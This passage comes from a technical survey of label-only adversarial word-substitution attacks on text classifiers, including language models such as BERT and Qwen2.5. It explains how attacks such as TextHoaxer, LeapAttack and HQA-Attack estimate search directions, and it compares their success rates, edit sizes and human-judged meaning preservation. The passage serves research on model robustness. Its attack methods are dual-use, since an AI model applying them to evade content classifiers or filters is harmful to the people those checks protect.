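ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)]/β · u, with β = 0.005.

The attack moves θ towards u if the nudge shortens the distance, and away from u otherwise. Cheng and colleagues average 20 such estimates. If each distance took ten queries, one step would need about 210, plus those for choosing the step size. On CIFAR-10, their attack changed images by an average Euclidean distance of 0.145 with 133,662 queries. Boundary Attack reached 0.150 with 220,144.

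Text has no midpoint between "charming" and "cute", so an attack can't run this binary search on a single word. Two attacks by Muchao Ye and colleagues instead search for directions in the space of word vectors.

In TextHoaxer, Ye and colleagues represent an altered text by a perturbation matrix P. Its row p_i is the difference between the vector of the replacement for word i and the vector of the original word, so an unchanged word has a row of zeros. The attack minimises

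−λ₁ · similarity + λ₂ · Σ‖p_i‖² + λ₃ · Σ|γ_i|

while the text stays misclassified, where γ_i is the size of row i with its sign. The second term prefers replacements close to the original words, and the third pushes small rows to exactly zero, which restores the original word.

To find a direction, TextHoaxer adds random noise βU to the matrix and converts each row back to the nearest synonym. It then puts these synonyms into the original text one at a time, largest changes first, until the label flips. If v′ is the resulting text and x′ the current one, the estimated gradient for word i is

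g_i = −[sim(x, v′) − sim(x, x′)]/β · u_i.

The formula resembles that of Cheng and colleagues, with similarity in place of distance. The victim's label only determines when the replacements stop. That still gives the attack some information about the boundary, because v′ is less similar to the original if more words had to change before the label flipped. Each random direction can take up to one query per replaced word, and the same direction has to work for every word in the text at once.

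Ye, Chen and colleagues, in *LeapAttack* (2022), estimate a direction from the labels themselves. LeapAttack first restores original words until the text is close to the boundary. For each word that is still changed, it then samples k synonyms, tries each in the text and records μ = 1 if the text stays misclassified and μ = −1 if it doesn't. The estimated direction is

g = [(μ₁ − μ̄)d₁ + … + (μ_k − μ̄)d_k]/(k − 1),

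where μ̄ is the average of the k answers and d₁ to d_k are the differences between each sampled synonym's vector and the current word's. The attack moves to the synonym that lies most nearly in direction g.

Suppose that three of four sampled synonyms keep the text misclassified and one restores the correct label. If these outcomes count as +1 and −1, their average is 0.5, and each successful synonym gets a weight of 0.17 while the failed one gets −0.5. The new word will lie mainly in the opposite direction from the failed synonym.

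This step is meant to move the text away from the boundary, into the region where the victim is more likely to keep misclassifying it. In the invented review, it could favour "devious" over "shrewd" and so make it possible to restore "charming", which HLBB's similarity ranking prevented. However, it assumes that the victim responds similarly to synonyms that lie in the same direction, even though the counter-fitted vectors do not come from the victim.

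If all k answers agree, every weight is zero and the k queries give no direction. With five synonyms, all the answers agree 6% of the time if each synonym has an even chance of keeping the label flipped, but 59% of the time if that chance is 90%. That explains why Ye and colleagues move the text towards the decision boundary before sampling.

HQA-Attack, by Liu and colleagues, also computes a direction among word vectors, but uses similarity alone. For each changed word, it first finds a "transition word", the most similar of five random synonyms that keep the text misclassified. It then samples five synonyms of the transition word and combines the differences between their vectors and its own:

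u = α₁(v₁ − v_t) + … + α₅(v₅ − v_t), with α_j = (s_j − s_t)/(|s₁ − s_t| + … + |s₅ − s_t|).

Here v_t is the transition word's vector and s_t is the similarity of the text that contains it, and v_j and s_j are the same for sample j. The direction shifts towards samples that raise the similarity and away from the others. Finally, the attack chooses the synonym closest to this direction that keeps the label flipped.

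Computing the direction u needs no queries, but finding the transition word takes five, and the final choice takes up to 50. An attacker could also calculate similarity exactly for all 50 synonyms without any queries, so using u to estimate where it rises mainly saves computation.

When Liu and colleagues replaced this optimisation stage with random synonyms that keep the label flipped, the effect was largest on AG News. The share of changed words rose from 8.8% to 11.3%, and similarity fell from 0.827 to 0.793. On MR, the two measures changed by only 0.4 points and 0.009. The experiment removes the transition word and the direction together, so it can't show whether the direction adds anything.

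### Scores from a local model

An attacker can also fit a small model to the victim's labels around one text and use that model's numbers as substitutes for the missing scores. *LimeAttack* does this with LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions. It makes as many copies of the text as the text has words, masks random words in each, and queries the victim for their labels. It then fits

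g(X) = θ₀ + θ₁I₁ + … + θ_nI_n,

where I_i is 1 if word i is present in the copy and 0 if the attack has masked it. The coefficient θ_i estimates how much word i contributes to the label, and the attack replaces words with large coefficients first.

Estimating each word's importance by fitting a model to the labels of masked copies requires 20 queries for a 20-word sentence, before the attack has tried any synonyms. The method can work before any synonym has flipped the label, but only if some of the masked copies change it, since otherwise there is nothing to fit. The estimates are noisy. If half of the 20 copies mask a given word, its coefficient depends on comparing ten labels with ten others, and the difference has a standard error of up to 0.22. A sentence of n words gives n labels for n + 1 coefficients, so the fit also depends partly on a penalty that favours simple models.

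Despite this noise, the ranking works better than choosing words at random. In attacks on BERT with a limit of 1,000 queries, it raised the success rate from 30.1% to 39.3% on MR and from 32.1% to 36.5% on SST-2. The SST-2 gain is 4.4 points, although the paper's text gives it as 6%. The average number of queries fell slightly, from 157 to 153 on MR and from 148 to 133 on SST-2.

LimeAttack then chooses, without the linear model, which partly altered texts to develop further. At each step it keeps ten texts, of which about a third are the most similar to the original, a third are the least similar, and the rest are chosen at random. On MR, the attack succeeded on 39.3% of texts with this mixture, compared with 35.8% when it kept only the most similar texts, 32.1% when it chose at random, and 31.5% when it kept only the least similar.

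Similarity was somewhat better than random choice even before a flip, although it contains no information about the victim. This may be because the search changes another word at every step, so it can't simply stay at the original text. The attack also counts a text as a success only if fewer than 10% of its words have changed. The mixture probably does better still because some of the less similar texts are closer to a flip.

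LIME adds up the contributions of single words, so it can miss words that matter only in combination. Liang and colleagues designed their pivot sets to capture such combinations, and report that LimeAttack often selects function words such as "of". In a small study, ten people generally judged PivotAttack's choices more reasonable than LimeAttack's. But a classifier may rely on words that people find unreasonable, so the study can't show which method better reflects how the victim classifier behaves.

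According to Liang and colleagues, VIWHard (2025) chooses words using a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from their context. Such a model can run on the attacker's own computer without querying the victim, but its scores are useful only to the extent that they agree with the victim. Liang and colleagues object that VIWHard, like LimeAttack, rates each word separately.

### Costs and evidence

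The table counts only queries that serve the signal itself, beyond those that check whether a text is misclassified.

| Signal | What it measures | Extra queries | Usable before the first flip? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of changed words (TextHacker) | Size of the edit | None | No | Tested only as part of the attack |
| Weight table (TextHacker) | Words that the flip depends on | None | No | Cuts changed words from 6.2% to 3.4% on IMDB |
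| Flip counts (LBA) | Positions linked to earlier flips | None | No | Raise flips among accepted texts from 21.8% to 28.8% on MR |
| Proxy score (images) | Stability of the wrong label under noise | 50 per score | No | Attack succeeds on 90% of images, with a median of 2.7 million queries |
| Retention precision (PivotAttack) | Words that keep the correct label in place | Up to a set share of the budget | Yes, if some masked copies flip | Raises success from 13.7% to 16.8% on Yelp |
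| Boundary distance (images) | Distance to a flip in one direction | About ten per distance | No, it needs a direction that leads to a flip | Smaller changes than Boundary Attack with fewer queries |
| Similarity at the flip (TextHoaxer) | Directions that allow a more similar text | Up to one per replaced word | No | Comparisons of whole attacks |
| Label direction (LeapAttack) | Synonyms that keep the text misclassified | k per changed word | No | Comparisons of whole attacks |
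| Similarity direction (HQA-Attack) | Synonyms that raise similarity | None | No | Optimisation stage cuts changed words from 11.3% to 8.8% on AG News |
| Linear model (LimeAttack) | Contribution of each word to the label | One per word of the text | Yes, if some masked copies flip | Raises success from 30.1% to 39.3% on MR |
| Masked language model (VIWHard) | Words that a separate model rates as important | None if the model runs locally | Yes | Comparisons of whole attacks |

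## Comparisons under the same query budget

The main evidence that the fitness signal helps in TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and VIWHard comes from comparing each whole attack with other attacks. Five studies compare attacks with a fixed number of queries per text, but they count success differently.

| Study | Queries per text | Limit on the altered text | Texts per test set | Includes HLBB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
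| Yu and colleagues | 2,000, or 500 for sentence pairs | Under 25% of words changed | 1,000 | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | None stated | 1,000 | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | 50 to 1,000, depending on text length | None stated | 500 | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | 100 | Base limit of 10% of words changed | 1,000 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 | At most 10% of words changed, similarity of at least 0.9 | 1,000 | No |

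### Scores against labels with 2,000 queries

Yu and colleagues compared label-only attacks with two attacks that use class probabilities, the 2018 genetic attack and the particle swarm attack. The 25% limit applied to every attack. Each cell gives the success rate in percent against BERT, then against WordCNN.

| Test set | 2018 attack (scores) | Particle swarm (scores) | HLBB (labels) | TextHacker (labels) |
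|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 65.6 / 72.9 | 74.4 / 80.7 | 65.8 / 71.1 | 73.1 / 78.3 |
| AG News | 40.5 / 70.0 | 45.8 / 83.5 | 54.7 / 74.0 | 63.2 / 81.7 |
| Yahoo | 64.2 / 62.0 | 64.7 / 52.7 | 82.0 / 78.7 | 87.2 / 84.5 |
| Yelp | 36.6 / 44.4 | 47.9 / 45.6 | 57.1 / 67.1 | 63.2 / 75.4 |
| IMDB | 50.9 / 59.6 | 60.3 / 55.6 | 77.0 / 74.0 | 81.5 / 77.8 |

On the three sets of long texts, HLBB beats both attacks that use scores, usually by more than 10 points. On MR, with its 20-word sentences, it only ties with the 2018 attack against BERT and loses to the swarm. Against WordCNN, HLBB loses to the 2018 attack on MR and to the swarm on AG News, the latter by 9.5 points. Across all 15 combinations of test set and victim, including WordLSTM, HLBB beats the 2018 attack in 14 and the swarm in 11.

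Text length affects the two kinds of attack differently. Random swaps can quickly flip the label of a long review, and HLBB can then greatly reduce the number of changed words. Its successful texts differ from the originals in 4.8% of words on IMDB, far below the limit, but in 11.4% on MR, where the limit allows only four changed words in an average sentence. The 2018 attack must build up its swaps over several generations, and its successful texts against BERT changed about two words on MR and eleven on IMDB.

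With a population of 30, each generation of the 2018 attack uses up to 29 × 4 + 30 = 146 queries, so a budget of 2,000 queries allows about 13 generations. With a population of four, each generation uses up to 16 queries, so the same budget allows more than 100. Yu and colleagues tested both population sizes on BERT and IMDB. Each cell gives the success rate, then the share of words changed.

| Population | 2018 attack | Particle swarm | HLBB | TextHacker |
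|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88.2%, 9.4% | 75.6%, 6.4% | 65.3%, 4.5% | 81.5%, 3.4% |
| 30 | 35.5%, 3.4% | 47.3%, 2.8% | 77.0%, 4.8% | 80.6%, 4.7% |

With a population of four texts, the 2018 attack succeeds more often than any label-only attack in the study, even on long texts, where the main comparison puts it far behind. The 9.4% is well within Yu and colleagues' own limit, though they treat it as a sign of poor exploration. They say they adjusted the population sizes of the two score-based attacks to improve performance, but they don't give the sizes used for the main results. The 50.9% in the main comparison therefore reflects a choice between more successes and smaller edits, and it isn't evidence that label-only attacks beat score-based ones on long texts. HLBB's advantage is that it makes smaller edits, changing about 10 words per review compared with 20.

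With 500 queries against BERT, the swarm attack, which uses probability scores, had the highest success rate on SNLI sentence pairs, at 70.7%. TextHacker reached 70.3%, the 2018 attack 67.2% and HLBB 57.2%. The order was the same on one of the two MNLI test sets, where TextHacker was further behind the swarm, and much the same on the other. Yu and colleagues attribute the swarm's lead to the extra information in the probabilities.

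However, an attacker hardly needs probabilities for texts this short. An eight-word sentence with four synonyms per word has 32 single swaps and 448 pairs of swaps. The 25% limit rules out changing more than two words, so at most 480 altered texts could count as a success. An attacker could try them all within 500 queries, using only labels, and find every success those synonyms allow. HLBB's shortfall on SNLI must therefore come largely from its search, unless the swarm attack used better synonyms.

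### Scores against labels with smaller budgets

Guo and colleagues based their budgets on the average number of queries that Jin's attack needs, which ranged from 110 on MR to 733 on IMDB. They counted every query, including those for initialisation. The label-only attacks they tested were HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, HQA-Attack and LBA. These all had the same success rate because they shared an initialisation. The figures below are for BERT.

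| Test set | Queries per text | Jin's attack (scores) | All label-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 / 100 / 150 | 13.7% / 51.9% / 73.2% | 90.7% / 93.6% / 94.6% |
| AG News | 100 / 200 / 300 | 16.1% / 36.2% / 55.9% | 78.0% / 86.0% / 87.7% |
| Yelp | 200 / 400 / 600 | 32.2% / 63.0% / 80.1% | 97.1% / 99.4% / 99.6% |
| IMDB | 400 / 700 / 1,000 | 40.3% / 66.0% / 75.0% | 87.3% / 88.8% / 93.3% |

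Jin's attack uses about 20 queries to rank the words of an MR sentence before it replaces any of them. It then tries up to 50 synonyms for one word after another, so a budget of 50 queries can run out during the first replacement. Random swaps need no ranking, and with no limit on the number of changed words, a text with a third of its words replaced counts as a success.

HLBB's extra successes come with larger edits. With 150 queries on MR, Jin's attack changed 14.9% of words and HLBB changed 24.1%. With 1,000 queries on IMDB, they changed 5.4% and 18.8%. These averages cover only successful attacks, so those for Jin's attack leave out many of the harder texts. But LBA, which succeeded on the same texts as HLBB, changed only 12.1% of words on MR and 3.7% on IMDB, so a label-only attack can match the edit size of an attack that uses scores at these budgets.

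A score-based attack had the higher success rate in only one comparison. Against WordCNN on AG News with 300 queries, Jin's attack succeeded on 89.2% of texts and the label-only attacks on 88.3%. The particle swarm also did well compared with HLBB on this classifier and test set, where WordCNN seems to change its label after fewer well-chosen swaps than BERT does.

### What a shared initialisation does to the comparison

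If random swaps fail to change a text's label, the later stages can't change it either. The 90.66% success rate on MR with 50 queries therefore measures only random substitution, not the effect of similarity, flip history or any other fitness signal.

Liu and colleagues use the same design. In their tests, random swaps lowered the accuracy of an ordinary BERT model on AG News to 2.8%. For models given three kinds of training meant to resist attacks, the swaps left accuracy at 21.7%, 12.6% and 18.6%, and each figure was again identical for all four attacks.

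The design allows a fair comparison of edit sizes because every average covers the same texts. The table gives the share of words changed in Guo and colleagues' attacks on BERT, from the smallest query budget to the largest.

| Test set | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 31.0% → 24.1% | 21.6% → 15.8% | 23.6% → 14.7% | 25.2% → 14.4% | 14.0% → 12.1% |
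| AG News | 39.3% → 29.0% | 25.4% → 17.7% | 31.8% → 15.8% | 33.7% → 14.9% | 14.3% → 12.7% |
| Yelp | 34.2% → 20.2% | 17.2% → 11.3% | 23.0% → 12.6% | 23.7% → 12.9% | 8.2% → 6.6% |
| IMDB | 22.9% → 18.8% | 14.1% → 8.8% | 19.9% → 9.3% | 17.9% → 10.1% | 4.2% → 3.7% |

HLBB changed the most words and had the lowest similarity in all 36 combinations of victim model, test set and budget, even though it is designed to maximise similarity. On MR with 50 queries, its average similarity was 0.720, compared with 0.848 for LBA.

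The smallest budgets barely test HLBB's genetic stage, because the queries run out before semantic similarity can guide much of the search. If random swaps change eight words of a 20-word sentence, initialisation uses eight queries and the reversion step uses up to 16. With a budget of 50, that can leave 26 queries for the genetic stage, where a single mutation can take 51.

With 1,000 queries, HLBB comes closer to the other attacks. In experiments on BERT by Liu and colleagues, it changed 14.5% of words on MR, about the same as LeapAttack (14.6%) and more than TextHoaxer (11.9%) or HQA-Attack (11.1%). On SNLI it changed 18.5%, slightly less than LeapAttack's 19.9%. LeapAttack uses the victim's labels to estimate its direction, but this gave it no clear advantage over HLBB on these short texts.

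The comparison with HQA-Attack is more informative because both attacks maximise similarity and require only that the label stays flipped. With the same starting texts and query budget, HQA-Attack reached an average similarity of 0.742 on MR and 0.738 on AG News, while HLBB reached 0.625 and 0.605. The two attacks differ mainly in how they search, so HLBB's poor results with limited queries are evidence against its search more than against similarity as a fitness function.

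### Conflicting results for HLBB on IMDB

Guo and colleagues report that HLBB attacks on BERT still leave 18.78% of words changed after 1,000 queries per review. Maheshwary and colleagues report 6.0% for BERT after initialisation and reversion, before the genetic stage begins.

The query limit alone can't explain this. Even a starting text with 67 words changed, or 31% of an average review, would need only about 200 queries for initialisation and reversion together. Liu and colleagues also allowed 1,000 queries and report 5.6% for HLBB on IMDB. Yu and colleagues report 4.8% with 2,000 queries, though they exclude texts with 25% or more of their words changed.

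HLBB's final edits may be larger in the study by Guo and colleagues partly because its starting edits were larger. The final texts change an average of 39.3% of words on AG News and 34.2% on Yelp, so the initialisation must have continued past HLBB's original limit of 30%. But HLBB runs by Liu and colleagues ended with small edits even though they also started from large ones, averaging 31.0% on IMDB against WordCNN.

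The victims differ too. Guo and colleagues took their BERT model from the TextAttack library, while Liu and colleagues used the models from earlier label-only studies. In the first case, random swaps failed to flip 6.7% of the IMDB reviews within 1,000 queries. In the second, BERT's accuracy fell to 0.1%. If the first model is harder to fool, every attack should need larger edits, and every attack did:

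| Attack on BERT, IMDB, 1,000 queries | Words changed (Liu) | Words changed (Guo) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 5.6% | 18.8% | 3.4 |
| TextHoaxer | 5.2% | 8.8% | 1.7 |
| LeapAttack | 5.0% | 9.3% | 1.8 |
| HQA-Attack | 3.6% | 10.1% | 2.8 |

Differences in the victim or the sampled reviews could explain a shared rise across all four attacks, perhaps by a factor of 1.7. HLBB's rise is twice as large, which suggests that the way it ran also changed. A reversion step that was missing or stopped very early would be consistent with this. The 18.8% is close to the 20.1% that Maheshwary and colleagues measured after initialisation alone. HQA-Attack left 17.2% of words changed on IMDB when Liu and colleagues removed its reversion step, although that test was against WordCNN.

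HLBB's slow progress also fits this explanation. Between 400 and 1,000 queries, its share of changed words fell only from 22.9% to 18.8%, a drop of about nine words per review. A working reversion step should restore many more words than that with fewer queries. But Guo and colleagues don't report HLBB's results after each stage, so the cause remains unknown, and their IMDB results are therefore weak evidence about how well similarity works as fitness.

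### Counting only small edits

Liang and colleagues compared PivotAttack with seven label-only attacks, using 100 queries per text. On MR against BERT, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of texts and HLBB on 36.6%. HLBB's rate is much lower than the 90.66% that Guo and colleagues report with half as many queries, mainly because Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes at most 10% of the words. This limit allows only one changed word in an 18-word sentence, and successful attacks on MR change about one word on average.

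The table gives success rates against BERT. The lengths are from Liang and colleagues, who used only SST-2 sentences of more than ten words. The Amazon set contains product reviews.

| Test set | Average words | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | TextHacker | PivotAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 18 | 36.6% | 37.0% | 37.6% | 38.5% | 47.5% |
| SST-2 | Over 10 | 17.8% | 18.7% | 22.5% | 19.2% | 30.6% |
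| Amazon | 79 | 13.7% | 11.1% | 12.0% | 14.8% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 133 | 6.4% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| Yahoo | 151 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 32.2% | 34.6% | 39.7% |

HLBB beats both TextHoaxer and LeapAttack on all three sets of longer texts and loses to both on the two sets of short ones. The same pattern holds against WordCNN and WordLSTM. Some of the differences are tiny. With 1,000 texts, a success rate of 6% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the order on Yelp could easily be chance. Even so, these results look nothing like those in the study by Guo and colleagues, where HLBB came last everywhere. An attack can find a small edit for many vulnerable texts and still have a poor average if that average also includes large edits on the remaining texts.

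PivotAttack's lead over the other attacks depends partly on how many words it is allowed to change. The limit starts at 10% of the words and rises by the number of remaining queries divided by the length of the text, up to a maximum that Liang and colleagues don't specify. With 50 queries left and 20 words in the text, the formula adds 250 percentage points, so in practice only the maximum matters. When the team fixed the limit at 10%, PivotAttack's success rate against WordLSTM fell from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 47.2% on MR. This left it about level with TextHacker (14.5%) on Yelp and slightly behind LimeAttack (48.3%) on MR.

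On sentence pairs, HLBB beat TextHacker in the new study by 23.6% to 22.1% on SNLI and by 43.6% to 38.2% on the matched MNLI set. Yu and colleagues had found the opposite with 500 queries and a looser limit, with TextHacker ahead by 13 and 10 points. TextHacker has to gather results before its weight table becomes useful, which may explain why it gains more from a larger budget.

### Attacks that succeed on different texts

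Two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different texts, so in *OASIS*, Chen and colleagues run three attacks in sequence within one budget of 1,000 queries. HQA-Attack runs first. If its result fails to flip the label or breaks a limit, VIWHard starts again from the original text with the remaining queries, and TextHacker follows if VIWHard fails too.

Chen and colleagues chose this sequence by testing candidates on 100 MR texts against BERT, then used it unchanged on other test sets and victims. Some of the results, including two for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language model, are:

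| Victim | Test set | HQA-Attack alone | Best single attack | Sequence of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | SST-2 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 52.3% |
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | Yahoo | 55.6% | 55.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5, not trained on the task | AG News | 19.3% | 53.6% (LimeAttack) | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5, trained on the task | Yahoo | 55.8% | 55.8% | 56.5% |

When HQA-Attack runs first, it has the full query budget, so the other two attacks can raise the success rate only on texts where it failed. They added almost 16 points against WordCNN on SST-2 and 41 points against the untrained Qwen2.5 on AG News. No single attack's success rate therefore comes close to measuring how many texts are vulnerable. A victim that withstands HLBB on a text may still misclassify it when another search tries the same synonyms.

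The gain may not come from different fitness signals, though. In one example, the three attacks replaced the same word with "smoothly", "gently" and "warmly", and only "warmly" worked. A second run of the same attack with different random choices might have found "warmly" too. Chen and colleagues don't allow an attack to appear twice in a sequence, so they have no control for the benefit of rerunning an attack.

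One of their results is also hard to reconcile with the procedure. HQA-Attack alone succeeds on 55.8% of Yahoo texts against the trained Qwen2.5, but another sequence that also starts with HQA-Attack succeeds on only 49.5%. Apart from chance, a sequence that runs HQA-Attack first with the full budget should do at least as well as HQA-Attack alone, and a gap of 6.3 points is large for 1,000 texts.

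### Language models run locally

Liang and colleagues also attacked two small language models running on their own hardware, Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (one billion). A "zero-shot" model received only a prompt describing the categories, while a "fine-tuned" model was also trained on the task. Each cell gives the success rate with 100 queries, first for HLBB and then for PivotAttack.

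| Test set | Gemma 3, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 52.6% / 62.2% | 35.9% / 44.1% | 24.5% / 32.1% |
| SST-2 | 49.2% / 54.6% | 37.0% / 52.6% | 26.8% / 29.6% |
| Yelp | 23.3% / 39.8% | 13.9% / 16.1% | 3.6% / 3.9% |
| Yahoo | 83.1% / 88.7% | 82.7% / 93.5% | 41.1% / 46.2% |

The high success rates on Yahoo come from models that could barely do the task. Before any attack, Qwen2.5 classified 23.7% of the texts correctly among ten categories, and Gemma 3 only 19.6%. An attack only has to change these few correct answers, many of which may have been narrow decisions. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose to 64.0% and the success rates roughly halved.

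After fine-tuning, all eight attacks succeeded on between 2.9% and 3.9% of the Yelp texts, rates that hardly differ given a standard error of about 0.6 points. The prompt also affects the success rate. When Liang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model reason step by step on SST-2, HLBB's success rate fell from 27.2% to 16.1% and PivotAttack's from 30.3% to 25.7%.

Fine-tuning the victim model on the task can reverse which attack succeeds more often. In Chen and colleagues' SST-2 results, LimeAttack succeeded on 47.2% of texts against the zero-shot Qwen2.5 and HQA-Attack on 18.5%. Against the fine-tuned model, HQA-Attack succeeded on 37.5% and LimeAttack on 22.9%. LimeAttack starts from the original text, while HQA-Attack works back from an altered text whose label has already flipped, so the better starting point seems to depend on the victim model.

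The two studies report very different results for the zero-shot Qwen2.5 on Yahoo, although they share two authors. TextHoaxer succeeded on 91.3% of texts with 100 queries in the PivotAttack study and on 15.6% with 1,000 queries in the OASIS study. The OASIS study required a similarity of 0.9, but changing 3% of the words in a long text would rarely lower the similarity below that. Chen and colleagues give neither the size of their Qwen2.5 model nor its accuracy before the attack, so the victim models may differ.

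Guo and colleagues tested two larger models, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, each with seven billion parameters. With 50 queries on MR, random initialisation flipped 89.6% of LLaMA 2's correct answers and 96.6% of Vicuna's, and LBA reduced the edits to 14.9% and 11.4% of words, respectively. They left out HLBB because of its results on smaller models.

### What changes along with the fitness

In each of these studies, the researchers' own method beats the other label-only attacks overall. The researchers chose the budgets and limits, and they ran their rivals' code on victim models that the rivals may never have tested. The ranking often changes when other researchers run the tests. HQA-Attack changed the fewest words in IMDB reviews when Liu and colleagues tested it, but Guo and colleagues found that it changed more words than TextHoaxer and LeapAttack with the same budget of 1,000 queries.

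Even a neutral tester would learn little about fitness from these attacks, because each pair differs in several ways.

| Comparison | Fitness | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 attack and HLBB | Wrong label's probability, or similarity | Starting text, mutation, choice of parents |
| HLBB and TextHacker | Similarity, or number of changed words | Weight table, words changed per step, population size |
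| HLBB and HQA-Attack | Similarity in both | Population or single text, order of restorations, choice of synonyms |
| HLBB and LBA | Similarity, or flip history combined with text quality | Acceptance of texts that lose the flip, queries only for accepted texts |

Yu and colleagues came close to a controlled test, but they varied the search and kept the fitness the same. When they replaced TextHacker's method of combining two texts with HLBB's crossover, the success rate on IMDB fell slightly, from 81.5% to 81.3%, and the share of changed words rose from 3.4% to 3.7%.

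None of the five studies isolates the effect of the fitness function. A test that did would run the same search with the same flipped texts, synonyms and query budget, and change only the score used to rank candidates: similarity in one run, the number of changed words in another, and a measure that includes the victim's probabilities in a third. Without such a test, a higher success rate or a smaller edit can't be credited to the fitness function alone.

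## Whether a high similarity score means the meaning survived

HLBB returns the most similar text it has found that flips the label. That text reveals a mistake by the victim classifier only if its meaning has stayed the same, which a high similarity score doesn't guarantee. Morris and colleagues give an example from Jin's attack, which requires a minimum similarity. The attack changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a film review, and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive. This counts as a successful attack, but many readers would also call the changed review positive.

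### Human judgements

People checked the altered texts from both genetic attacks. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge the sentiment of 100 altered film reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also rated 100 pairs of original and altered reviews from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, only slightly on the similar side of the midpoint of 2.5, although Alzantot and colleagues call the perceived difference small.

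To evaluate HLBB, Maheshwary and colleagues had evaluators label a random quarter of the altered texts from IMDB and SNLI without seeing the true labels. Their labels matched the originals for 96% of the IMDB texts and 92% of the SNLI texts. The evaluators also rated similarity as 0, 0.5 or 1, averaging 0.93 for IMDB and 0.90 for SNLI. Maheshwary and colleagues don't report how many evaluators they used.

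On SNLI, the encoder's average score for HLBB's texts was 0.45, half the human rating. The two scales aren't equivalent, but on IMDB the figures were close (0.89 and 0.93). A low score on a short sentence may therefore be weak evidence that its meaning changed.

The human ratings may be too generous, though. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and collected ten answers for each text. The 2018 genetic attack averaged 2.70 and Jin's attack 3.28, both well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues consider the minimum. Readers can recognise that a review is still negative but think its meaning has changed.

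People also mislabel unaltered texts, but none of these figures for matching labels comes with a figure for those texts. The largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), includes that control. It surveyed 378 people about reviews of up to 50 words, altered by nine attacks that use class probabilities. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones.

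The genetic attacks did better than most. Jia and colleagues' faster version of the 2018 attack scored 84.2%, and another genetic attack scored 87.5%. Neither score differs significantly from that of the originals. The particle swarm attack scored 63.5%, and two attacks that take replacement words from a language model scored 55.4%, little better than guessing.

The faster genetic attack also had the best rating for preserved meaning, but that rating was only 2.67 out of 4, between "somehow" and "almost". Participants thought a computer had altered 46.5% of the attack's texts and 21.4% of the originals.

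*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), an earlier study, had more favourable results. Crowdworkers were only 2% less accurate on altered IMDB reviews than on the originals. They also rated the similarity of identical texts, which is a useful control because people don't always give identical texts the top score.

### Why HLBB's texts did worse in 2026

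Guo and colleagues tested HLBB and four later label-only attacks by having 10 volunteers label 50 altered texts for each attack on each test set. The attacks targeted BERT and were allowed 100 queries per text on MR and 700 on IMDB. The word counts and similarities are averages over all successful attacks, not just the 50 labelled texts.

| Attack | MR: words changed | MR: similarity | MR: right label | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: similarity | IMDB: right label |
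|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 27.2% | 0.747 | 62.8% | 19.9% | 0.855 | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 16.9% | 0.842 | 66.0% | 10.0% | 0.937 | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 17.0% | 0.844 | 67.5% | 10.9% | 0.923 | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 16.2% | 0.854 | 65.2% | 14.0% | 0.899 | 88.3% |
| LBA | 12.4% | 0.869 | 70.4% | 3.9% | 0.975 | 90.6% |

Random guessing would get about 50% right on either test set, so 64.4% on IMDB is poor, far below the 96% in HLBB's own study. The query limit probably explains part of the gap. HLBB originally had no limit and changed about seven words in an average IMDB review, but it changed about 43 when limited to 700 queries.

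Maheshwary and colleagues discarded texts with more than 25% of their words changed, so their evaluators never saw the largest edits. In the 2026 experiment, the average share of words changed on MR was above that limit. The HLBB study didn't include MR, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 62.8%.

However, the size of the edits can't fully explain the IMDB result. Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o label texts that the attacks had produced with 400 queries. In the IMDB texts, HLBB changed 22.9% of the words, with a similarity of 0.825, and LeapAttack changed 19.9%, with a similarity of 0.844. Yet GPT-4o gave the original label to 61.0% of HLBB's texts and 88.9% of LeapAttack's. On Yelp, HLBB changed even more words (34.2%), and GPT-4o still gave the original label to 92.6% of its texts.

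HQA-Attack also maximises similarity, and people gave 88.3% of its IMDB texts the right label. This is another sign that HLBB's IMDB run went wrong, so its 64.4% is weak evidence against using similarity as a fitness function.

On MR, people mislabelled about a third of the texts from every attack. With 50 texts, each percentage has a standard error of up to about 7 points, so the differences between attacks on MR could be due to chance, but HLBB's gap on IMDB is too large for that.

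### GPT-4o as a judge

Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each altered text still had its original label and whether the model could fully understand the text. For this evaluation they used the smallest query budgets, from 50 queries on MR to 400 on IMDB.

| Test set | Correct label on original texts | Original label kept: HLBB | Original label kept: LBA | Fully understood: HLBB | Fully understood: LBA |
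|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 28.4% | 38.0% |
| AG News | 89.4% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 9.7% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 92.6% | 94.7% | 15.6% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 61.0% | 91.9% | 32.2% | 68.0% |

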